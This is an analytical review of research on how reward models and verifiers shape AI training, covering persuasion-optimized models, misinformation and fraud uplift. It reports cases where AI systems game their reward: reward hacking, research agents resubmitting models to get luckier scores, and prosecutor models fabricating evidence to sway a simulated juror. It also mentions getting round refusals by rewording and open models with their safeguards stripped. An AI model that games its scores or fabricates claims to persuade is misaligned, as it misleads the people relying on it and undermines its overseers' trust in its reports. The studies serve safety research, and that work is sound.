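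For an assistant that succeeds 5% of the time, cutting f from 0.10 to 0.01 makes learning 1.7 times as fast. Once half of its answers are good, the same cut makes learning only about 1.1 times as fast. The initial success rate affects learning speed more than f does. Even with a perfect verifier, an assistant that succeeds 1% of the time learns at about a tenth of the speed of one that succeeds 5% of the time, and one that never succeeds doesn't learn at all.

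In this theoretical model, random errors slow training but don't change where it ends. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python and found the predicted switch from learning to decline where t − f crosses zero. But training budgets are finite, so slower training can still lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi report that when t − f was 0.3, the trained model finished with a score of 14.6 or 16.0, depending on the kind of error, compared to 20.8 with clean rewards. The theoretical model also leaves out errors that the assistant can learn to trigger, which lead to reward hacking.

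In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) directly compared selection and reinforcement learning, using a one-billion-parameter model and two damaged versions of an exact checker for school math problems. One version reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, which gave it the same error rates as the worse verifier above. The other checked only whether the answer had the right format. Hou did two training runs with each damaged checker and always measured the results with an exact checker.

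| Checker | Correct with best of 32 attempts | Correct on one attempt after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| Exact | 77.2% | 44.4% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 42.1% and 45.9% |
| Format only | 21.3% | 26.0% and 22.5% |

Random errors in the verifier removed 43% of the possible gain from selection but almost none of the gain from training. Selection picks one of 32 answers, and the verifier may wrongly accept any of the bad ones. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so random errors largely cancel out. Improving a verifier that makes random errors therefore helps a developer more with selection than with training. The format checker barely helped with either, although the model trained with it learned to produce the right format 97% of the time.

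Hou's experiment also shows when reinforcement learning stalls. Without examples in its prompt, the model solved 0.08% of the problems, so a group of eight attempts had a 99.4% chance of containing no success. When every attempt fails, none scores above average, so the algorithm can't learn from the group even if the checker is perfect. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, and the algorithm could then learn from 80% of groups.

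Researchers disagree about whether training can go beyond what a model already does occasionally. Rad and colleagues argue that it mostly makes existing successes more frequent, and cite findings that the number of problems a model can solve in many tries sometimes shrinks after training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a model that hadn't finished pre-training improved success both on the first try and within 32 tries. It also found that models that did better within a given number of tries before this training generally did better after it, so a developer can estimate in advance whether a good evaluator will help.

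### Critique and revision

A written critique can identify what the assistant should change in its answer, while a score only rates the answer's quality. Once the assistant has revised the answer, a developer can give it to the user or add it to the training data.

This route yields little improvement when the critic doesn't identify what is wrong. In Kumar and colleagues' revision experiment, even a judge that was given the user's request helped hardly more than telling the assistant to revise. An exact list of the unmet requirements, generated by a program, helped most.

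A critic may also misjudge answers to problems it can solve. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on both solving problems and choosing between two answers to them. The models misjudged 14% to 37% of the problems they could solve. With the correct answer in the prompt, judging accuracy rose to about 95%. Critique therefore helps most when someone has already prepared an answer key or a test, which is also when Wei's law predicts fast progress.

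### Benchmark accuracy and downstream gains

These calculations use known error rates. In practice, developers choose an evaluator by its benchmark score, which predicts some gains much better than others.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts, mostly by having them pick the one correct answer out of four. It then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 attempts by the same assistant on seven sets of tasks. Benchmark scores correlated with the assistant's results at 0.87, which is strong evidence that more accurate reward models are better at selecting answers.

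For reinforcement learning, the relation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the resulting assistant was much weaker. The researchers trained the same assistant with each of 17 reward models. Those with very low scores gave poor results, but reward models built from the same base model as the assistant produced similarly good assistants with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped because they were built from a different base model. A developer who picked the highest-scoring reward model could therefore end up with a worse assistant.

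*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also found that, among the best reward models of its time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. *R-Align* (2026) trained an assistant with each of two judges that had similar benchmark scores. The reward rose in both cases, but one assistant kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

The size of the evaluator is a somewhat better guide. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Training with the largest produced the best chat assistant. Compared with the smallest, it raised the score on a math competition by about three points but changed the score on code by less than one point. *RANGER* (2026) trains an agent to search networks of linked information. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter judge with a 24-billion-parameter one improved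 the agent considerably, but going up to 128 billion added very little. The smallest judge also gave the most generous scores.

### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

A benchmark usually checks whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, not how far apart it scores them. Suppose one reward model scores three answers, from worst to best, as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them as 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank every pair correctly, but the second scores a poor answer almost as high as an excellent one.

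Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be very slow when reward variance is low, meaning that the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the assistant is likely to give. Other things being equal, the minimum training time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so it is ten times longer if the variance is 1,000 times smaller. Since the variance depends on which answers are likely, a reward model that works well for training one assistant can work poorly for another.

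In one experiment, a model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained with different reward models, using a strong reward model as the ground truth. The model improved more slowly with a perfectly accurate copy of the ground truth that had smaller gaps between scores than with reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the model's own answers correctly. During the first couple of passes through the data, it improved more with one of the less accurate reward models than with the ground truth. Across the reward models, improvement after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy.

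The negative figure partly reflects the deliberately hampered copy, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. In longer runs, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner and sometimes led to reward hacking. The theorem also concerns training on raw scores, whereas GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so shrinking all the gaps equally should matter less there. The size of the gaps doesn't matter for best-of-n selection, and Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This helps explain why RewardBench 2 predicts the results of selection much better than those of training.

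Some errors in a reward model even speed up learning. Suppose an assistant often gives a mediocre answer and rarely an excellent one. Accurate rewards reinforce the mediocre answer because it is common and better than the assistant's average answer, and training can get stuck there. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score prevents this. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen in a simplified setting. The paper also introduces accuracy measures that weight errors by how much they harm training. These measures usually predicted the trained assistant's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

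The misuse argument's premise that an accurate evaluator speeds up development is therefore sound for selection but too simple for training, where the speed also depends on how far apart the evaluator's scores are, which assistant is being trained, and whether that assistant can exploit the evaluator's errors.

### Judges that learn to solve

Evaluators and assistants are increasingly the same model. Sun and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter judge to solve each problem before comparing two answers to it, with half of the reward for the solution and half for the verdict. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 72.7%. It also became less likely to misjudge problems it could solve, and this reduction was more than twice as large as the one from rewarding the verdict alone.

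Among the models compared, those that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers. This complicates the claim that evaluators drive capabilities, because capabilities also improve evaluators. When a company's judges and assistants improve in the same year, both may be benefiting from a stronger base model. Experiments that change only the evaluator, such as Hou's, are better evidence of its contribution.

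### Rubrics and self-checked mathematics

Verifier's law is more important if it applies beyond math and code. Rubrics are an attempt to extend it to areas such as medicine, where answers can rarely be checked against a key. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and a judge checks each item.

In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, the quality of the rubric mattered as well as the judge's accuracy, since even an accurate judge can't add what the rubric leaves out. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, an assistant trained on medical questions scored 35.9 on a health benchmark when the rubric writers had a reference answer, and 32.0 when they didn't. Mahmoud and colleagues found that under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited rubric items that the answer didn't satisfy rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend under a strong judge.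 Even so, judges working without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the prompts.

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because researchers can remove the answer key. One method treats the model's most common answer as correct and rewards the answers that match it. In an experiment by Zuo and colleagues, only 37% of these majority answers were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were, because even when the majority answer was wrong, most other wrong answers didn't match it and so correctly earned nothing. Training raised the model's score on a math competition from 12.9 to 40.2, although Gupta and Joshi warn that this model may have seen the problems before. The method failed on larger training sets. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the model's measured reward kept rising.

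A small amount of outside checking fixed much of this. *JURY-RL*, by Chen, X. and colleagues, used a program called Lean to check a formal proof of the majority answer before rewarding it. Averaged across nine benchmarks, the resulting assistants did about as well as those trained with the answer key, for example 35.40 against 35.56. About 84.5% of the answers the proof pipeline accepted were correct, close to the 83% for the better verifier in the worked example. This is some of the best support for verifier's law, since an easy, independent check replaced the missing answers.

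### The same speed-up in safety research

The score in these methods need not measure a dangerous skill, or even a useful one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used the same process to make models safer. Their August 2026 paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reports that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

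The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five on one failure at a time. An agent read earlier research and the team's results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. The score combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved every one. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The loop resembles selection, because the best methods stayed on a leaderboard, and revision, because agents built on one another's written reports. In single runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score with these reports and 17.1% without them.

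For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Separately, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and on each of these the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, though the agents' figure is somewhat inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas, so the comparison mainly shows how much fast feedback can help.

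That feedback was possible because people had already written benchmarks that defined and measured each failure. The agents could therefore test 1,601 methods without waiting for a person to judge each one. The researchers could also keep one benchmark hidden to check whether an improvement was real, which mattered because methods optimized on just one benchmark didn't generalize. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

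*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier project with the same advantage, in which agents worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The score measured how far a method closed the remaining gap to a model trained on correct labels. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 97% of this gap after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They could make such steady progress because correct labels existed from which to compute the score.

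Much of safety research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many safety research tasks are hard to supervise, so automated research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system. Judges are still far from providing the missing score. Their results on *TASTE* were near chance, so an agent that optimized for such verdicts would have almost nothing to learn from.

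Accurate evaluators therefore help safety most where someone has already defined the failure and built a test for it. Chen and colleagues warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their loop would also run unchanged on a benchmark with the opposite aim, such as rewarding compliance with harmful requests, or on a reward model that predicts how persuasive a message is.

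## Evaluators of persuasion and the production of misinformation

An evaluator can also score how well a message changes people's minds. Developers can make an assistant more persuasive by using that score to choose its replies or to train it. This is the most direct test of the misuse argument, because propagandists and scammers need to be persuasive. Three experiments have used an evaluator in this way and also counted the falsehoods that the more persuasive assistant produced.

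### A reward model trained on changes of opinion

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues paid British adults to discuss politics with language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the position again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation. The study covered 19 models and 707 positions. It had 42,357 participants, some of whom took part more than once, and the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

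To build the evaluator, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuader wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the last experiment), and this reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect, a method called best-of-n selection.

Two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, had an average effect of 7.3 points without the reward model. Selection with the reward model added 2.32 points, an increase of about a third. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. The human data produced a much smaller gain when the researchers used it for the more familiar method of training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This added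 only 0.26 points, which could be chance.

Commercial models benefited much less. Their average effect was already 9.8 points, and the reward model added only 0.63, with no gain in one of the two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models give more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. They also think a better procedure would achieve more. Each persuader had instructions to use one strategy, such as telling stories or citing facts, and the reward model could only select among replies that followed the same instructions.

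The result for the smallest model matters most for misuse. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint of July 2025, using an evaluator to select replies raised the persuasive effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6. A model as small as this Llama can run on a laptop, where no company can monitor it or block its output. But the evaluator was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and it had to score a dozen replies at every turn. Avoiding commercial providers altogether would have required an open reward model, which the study didn't test, and tens of thousands of conversations with real people to train it on.

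### More claims, fewer of them accurate

When the reward model chose the Llama models' replies, conversations contained 1.15 more factual claims on average, and the share of claims rated accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. A language model with web search rated the claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The number of claims was one of the best predictors of persuasion in the study. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points. At that rate, 1.15 more claims would account for only about 0.35 of the reward model's 2.32 points, so it had probably also learned to recognize other features of persuasive replies.

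Accuracy may have fallen because false claims persuade people better than true ones, or because a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. When they told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary instructions to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all conditions, after they adjusted for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion. However, the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the test provides little evidence about how well a carefully chosen lie would work.

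False claims misinform readers even when they don't make a message more persuasive. The researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations that combined the most effective models, instructions and training methods. These shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They averaged 22.5 claims each, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

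The reward model can account for only part of that increase. For commercial models, a developer's ordinary updates made more difference than the reward model, so a propagandist using GPT-4o would have gained more by waiting for the March 2025 version than by building this evaluator. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

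The effects were fairly durable, with between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remaining a month later. It is less certain that they would occur outside a survey, because the most persuasive conversations were long and fact-heavy, and people may not choose to have them unless they are paid.

### Simulated shoppers, voters and readers

A simulated audience is a cheaper substitute for tens of thousands of paid conversations. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o-mini play 20 characters who chose between two messages. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two versions, the characters voted, and the model then trained on the winner.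 In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the characters would say about each version.

Training took one or two hours on a single chip for each model and task. El and Zou then had the trained models compete against their former selves before the same kind of audience, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in 1,024 messages per task. These are the results for text feedback:

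| Model and task | Contests won after training | Content checked for | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, posts | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Llama, posts | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |
| Qwen, campaigns | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Llama, campaigns | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
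| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |

The relative changes sound more alarming than the absolute ones. The 189% rise means that GPT-4o flagged about 49 of Qwen's posts instead of 17. The 40% rise in Qwen's sales pitches comes from about four more pitches out of 1,024, and the trained model barely won more sales. Llama's posts became more popular while the share with disinformation fell. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, which makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was, because the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

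"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, since GPT-4o looked only for numbers that were not in the source. In one case, an article reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post put the figure at 80. That is a real error, but the same rule would flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere and miss an invented quotation that contained no number. A person who checked 20 of the posts agreed with GPT-4o on 18, but 20 posts are too few to establish the error rate for something that occurs in 2% to 8% of posts.

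The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou give two examples of the characters in theirs, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. They repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training again made the messages more popular, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average. In posts, it rose in one of four combinations of model and training method and fell in the other three. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaigns increased with both audiences, although populist language, such as a promise to "fight for the people", isn't necessarily false.

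El and Zou also tested one trained model on people. They showed 49 pairs of Llama's sales pitches to 38 participants, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated shoppers had preferred it in 55.9%. The significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although they concern only 49 pairs, so the p-value overstates how certain the result is. The result is still good evidence that a developer can use a simulated audience to make advertising more appealing to real people.

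The participants' preference for the trained model's pitches isn't evidence that people prefer deceptive advertising. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have misrepresented the product, so the participants must have liked something else about the writing.

### A simulated juror's belief as the reward

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,221 criminal cases tried at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, which makes falsehoods easier to count because researchers know exactly what information the persuader had. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor and spoke three times. After each speech, a larger model playing a juror estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability,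 plus a small bonus for using the right format.

Reinforcement learning made the models much more persuasive. A "stubborn" juror began with a probability of 10%. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised it by 49 points and Qwen3-8B by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, close to the maximum of 90. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

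In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note found in a back room and about surveillance video from a public house. Neither was on the list of evidence, and the trial took place long before surveillance video existed.

The prosecutors also misdescribed real evidence more often and began telling the juror what to believe. The fabrication carried over to two settings they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice, where Qwen3-8B's fabrications more than doubled.

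Some of these fabrications may have been mistakes. Wei and colleagues took false claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether the claims were true, given the evidence. Claims from later in training were easier to recognize as false, but the models became worse at recognizing false claims as training progressed. A trained prosecutor might therefore repeat a fabrication without any sign that it could tell the claim was false.

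The experiment favored fabrication. The juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it did reveal "is always true". The juror couldn't see the list, so it couldn't check the prosecutor's claims. The prosecutor was told to be honest, but its reward didn't depend on honesty. Most people would know that a Victorian pub had no surveillance video, and a real juror would also hear from the defense.

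The same language model that played the juror also counted the fabrications. As an auditor, it could check each claim against the list of evidence. Human annotators reviewed its verdicts on 30 cases and largely agreed with them (0.81 after allowing for chance). But they saw the model's verdict before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. The 30 cases came from untrained prosecutors and from prosecutors trained with a penalty for misconduct. None came from the prosecutors that made more than six fabrications per case, so the increase in fabrications is less well checked than the starting rate.

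### What reduced the fabrications

Wei and colleagues sorted persuasion strategies into 31 acceptable ones, such as logical argument, and 11 misaligned ones, such as false information and threats. They then tried four ways of keeping the prosecutor to the acceptable ones:

- They put definitions of all 42 strategies in the prompt and prohibited the misaligned ones.
- They first trained the prosecutor on 614 clean examples, written either by the same model or by the stronger GPT-5.4-mini.
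- They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that the auditor found.
- They trained the prosecutor to recognize fabricated claims.

The rules and examples helped at first, but most of the benefit disappeared during reinforcement learning. In some cases, the prosecutor correctly listed the prohibited strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its speech. Training it to recognize fabrications taught it to do so almost perfectly, but hardly changed the number of misaligned strategies.

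The penalty was the only measure that remained effective under further training. The table shows changes in the number of misaligned strategies per case and in how far the prosecutor moved the juror's belief.

| Measure | Misaligned strategies, 4B model | Misaligned strategies, 8B model | Movement of belief, 4B and 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only, before reinforcement learning | −6% | −14% | – |
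| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini examples, before reinforcement learning | −45% | −16% | – |
| Rules and penalty, after 200 steps | −57% | −55% | +27% and +26% |
| Rules, GPT-5.4-mini examples and penalty, after 200 steps | −72% | −61% | +31% and +49% |

These measures make the model less persuasive. Without them, training increased the shift in belief by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. A company that wanted to sell more, and didn't suffer the consequences of the falsehoods, would have a reason to leave the penalty out.

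The size of the penalty also limits its effect. The penalty for using one misaligned strategy is 0.3, so the strategy is still worthwhile if it raises the juror's belief by more than 30 points. The auditor gives a yes-or-no verdict on each strategy, so a prosecutor who has invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without further penalty. This may partly explain why the penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortive ones, which include fabrication. An obvious next experiment would be to penalize each fabricated claim.

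The same auditor supplied the penalty and measured the result, so some of the improvement could be misconduct that it had stopped detecting. The human review is reassuring because it included prosecutors trained with the penalty. But the method needs an auditor that has the facts. Wei and colleagues had a complete list of evidence for every case, and they report that the auditor couldn't reliably detect fabrications when simply prompted to look for them. It had to go through the list and sort each unsupported statement into a category. A company that sells kitchen appliances can write such a list from its own product information. For political arguments, which can make claims about anything, the auditor would have to be a fact-checker like the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, which is slower and less certain.

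A provider can also refuse to train a persuasive model. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on their campaign task, OpenAI's service rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted the sales and social media tasks. The penalty helps developers who want a model to persuade honestly, but a propagandist who trains an open model on their own hardware can leave it out and doesn't need a provider's approval.

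### Whether persuasion needs falsehood

These experiments support the conclusion that rewarding a model for changing minds does not in itself reward truthfulness, so the amount of falsehood the model produces depends on what the audience believes and can check. They do not show that a better evaluator of persuasion leads to more misinformation.

| Study | Who judged persuasion | Who counted falsehoods | Change in falsehoods |
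|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | People | A model, checked against professional fact-checkers | Small increase |
| El and Zou | Simulated audience, with one test on people | A model that looked for new numbers | Increase or decrease, depending on model and audience |
| Wei and colleagues | Simulated juror told to believe the evidence | A model with the full list of evidence | Large increase |

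The largest increase occurred where the listener had no defense against lies, and the increase was much smaller in the only experiment where people's opinions determined the reward. This comparison is only suggestive, because the methods also differed. Wei and colleagues changed the persuader through 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Hackenburg and colleagues only chose among replies that an unchanged model had already written. A model trained on people's reactions for as long as the prosecutors were trained on the juror's might learn to lie much more. El and Zou suggest the opposite possibility, that real users would draw on what they know and penalize fabrications. None of the three studies tested a model trained for that long on people's reactions.

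Honest methods also worked. Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 simulated trials that included all three of the prosecutor's speeches to see which strategies were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, after allowing for the strength of each case. False information had one of the strongest associations, but logical argument was also associated with larger changes. Prosecutors trained with a penalty became more persuasive while using fewer misaligned strategies, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. An evaluator of persuasion can therefore help a health agency as well as a propagandist, and the amount of falsehood depends partly on how its owner writes the reward.

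A persuader could also misinform using only true statements, by arguing for a false conclusion and leaving out whatever contradicts it. All three counting methods looked for false or unsupported statements, so they would have missed such omissions.

### Nine tests of persuasion that disagree

The inference also assumes that persuasiveness is a single ability, so that a model that scores higher on one test would also be better at persuading people in general. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same 15 models. They used the same simulated listener and judge wherever a test needed one, which should have made the tests agree more.

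The rankings had little in common. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Eight of the tests gave consistent results when the researchers compared one half of a test's items with the other. Among these eight, the average rank correlation between two tests was 0.25, or 0.29 after correcting for random error. Most of the agreement came from weak models, which ranked near the bottom on nearly every test. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was 0.00.

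The next table lists the eight consistent tests and shows the rank correlation between each test's scores and the models' general capability, as measured by a knowledge test and an instruction-following test.

| What the model had to do | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Win support for an opinion on a social or political issue | 0.90 |
| Justify a choice between two arguments | 0.65 |
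| Persuade someone to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Get someone to say a secret word without noticing | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant person into a harmless request | 0.50 |
| Play a con artist and obtain a donation | −0.04 |
| Write misleading evidence for a false claim | −0.57 |

More capable models did worse at supporting false claims largely because they declined to support them. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of defending it. When it did defend the claim, it convinced the simulated listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. It may have defended the more believable claims, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but its low score clearly doesn't show that it lacks the ability. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of the secret-word game and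 nearly every attempt at the con-artist game, so those scores don't measure its ability either.

Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that a persuasion score reflects both a model's ability to persuade and its willingness to do so. When they excluded refusals, the average correlation between tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34. The five tests of open argument correlated moderately with one another (0.56), while the three that required deception or manipulation had almost no correlation with those five or with one another (0.03). This split could be due to chance, since the researchers tried 18 ways of grouping the eight tests. They also had to adapt the tests to a common setup, and a different simulated listener might have changed the rankings.

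### Optimizing one of the tests

Suppose a developer picks the best of 15 models on one test and wants to know how it will do on another. If scores on both tests are roughly normally distributed, the chosen model is expected to score 1.74 standard deviations above average on the first test. With a correlation of 0.25 between the tests, its expected advantage on the second is a quarter of that, or 0.43 standard deviations. Among the most advanced models, where the correlation is zero, it has no expected advantage on the second test.

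This weakens the argument that evaluators help malicious users select models. A scammer who chose a model by its score for political argument would learn little about how well it extracts money from people. It also makes a single low score less reassuring to a developer. If a company tested its model only on the con-artist game and recorded almost no donations, the result might reflect a refusal, which a user could perhaps get around with different wording.

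A ranking of finished models doesn't show how training one of them on a single test would affect its scores on the others, because the 15 models differ in size, training data and safety training all at once. Such training could still improve the other scores, for instance by making the model more willing to argue for whatever the user wants. That is a plausible route to misuse with open models, whose owners can train away refusals. To test this, researchers would have to train one model on each of the nine tests in turn and measure the results on the other eight, preferably with some human listeners.

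Each existing experiment tests only some kinds of transfer. El and Zou's sales training carried over from simulated shoppers to people, but within the same task. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model learned from conversations with GPT-4o and still made Llama more persuasive, but on the same kind of political issues. In the Old Bailey experiment, the prosecutors also fabricated claims on new subjects, where these might not have persuaded a listener who knew the facts. Optimizing a model for one test of persuasion could therefore make it more persuasive only in that setting but less truthful in others, and a test that measures only persuasion wouldn't reveal the loss of truthfulness.

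## Fraud, harassment and how much harm is owed to the evaluator

A more skilled or persuasive assistant adds to fraud only if it lets people do more harm than they could with the tools they already have. An evaluator contributes indirectly, by helping developers build the assistant, so it adds to the harm only if they couldn't have built an equally useful one without it.

### Uplift and its baseline

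Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring harmful uplift as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the AI / performance of people without it

The control group, which works without the AI, still has search engines, manuals and other ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means the AI adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If nobody in the control group can do the task and some people with the AI can, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as the most serious warning. They also recommend testing the AI alone to find out whether the person contributes anything. Researchers can't ethically have people commit real fraud, so they need harmless stand-in tasks, and results on those tasks may predict real crime poorly.

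U is a ratio, so a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give a U of 2. Studies should report the underlying rates too.

Leaving out the control group can make a model look more dangerous than it is. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes an exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Policymakers and the media took notice, but nobody had checked whether the students could have found the same information with a search engine. Later studies that made such comparisons had less clear results. Vaccaro and colleagues note that reports on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, rarely include a baseline either.

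To isolate the evaluator's contribution, researchers also need to compare two assistants built from the same base model but trained with different evaluators. Suppose people complete 20% of a stand-in task unaided, 30% with an assistant trained on the old evaluator's scores, and 33% with one trained on the new evaluator's scores. The assistant's uplift rises from 1.5 to 1.65, so the new evaluator contributed a factor of 1.1. The 1.65 figure would overstate the new evaluator's effect because it includes the uplift the old assistant already provided. None of the studies of fraud and harassment below included this comparison.

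### Advice for fraudsters

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much useful information a criminal could get from 14 language models. The researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, worked with law enforcement on three scenarios: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. Each conversation had 12 fixed prompts covering the stages of the crime, and the study included 20,088 evaluations.

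A GPT-4.1 judge scored each response from 1 to 6 on both actionability and information access. Actionability measured whether a criminal could use the material as it was, with a 4 meaning it was ready to use. Information access measured how far the response went beyond what a web search would give, with a 4 meaning detailed guidance that included troubleshooting.

| | Scored 2 or below | Scored 4 or above | Scored 4 or above, models without safeguards |
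|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 88.5% | 5.6% | 22.5% |
| Information access | 67.5% | 7.5% | 10.7% |

The last column covers two open models that other people had altered to remove their safeguards. One of them, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, had the highest predicted actionability of all 14 models on prompts with a disguised criminal purpose, at 3.26, compared with 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mai and colleagues found no clear tendency for larger or newer models to score higher.

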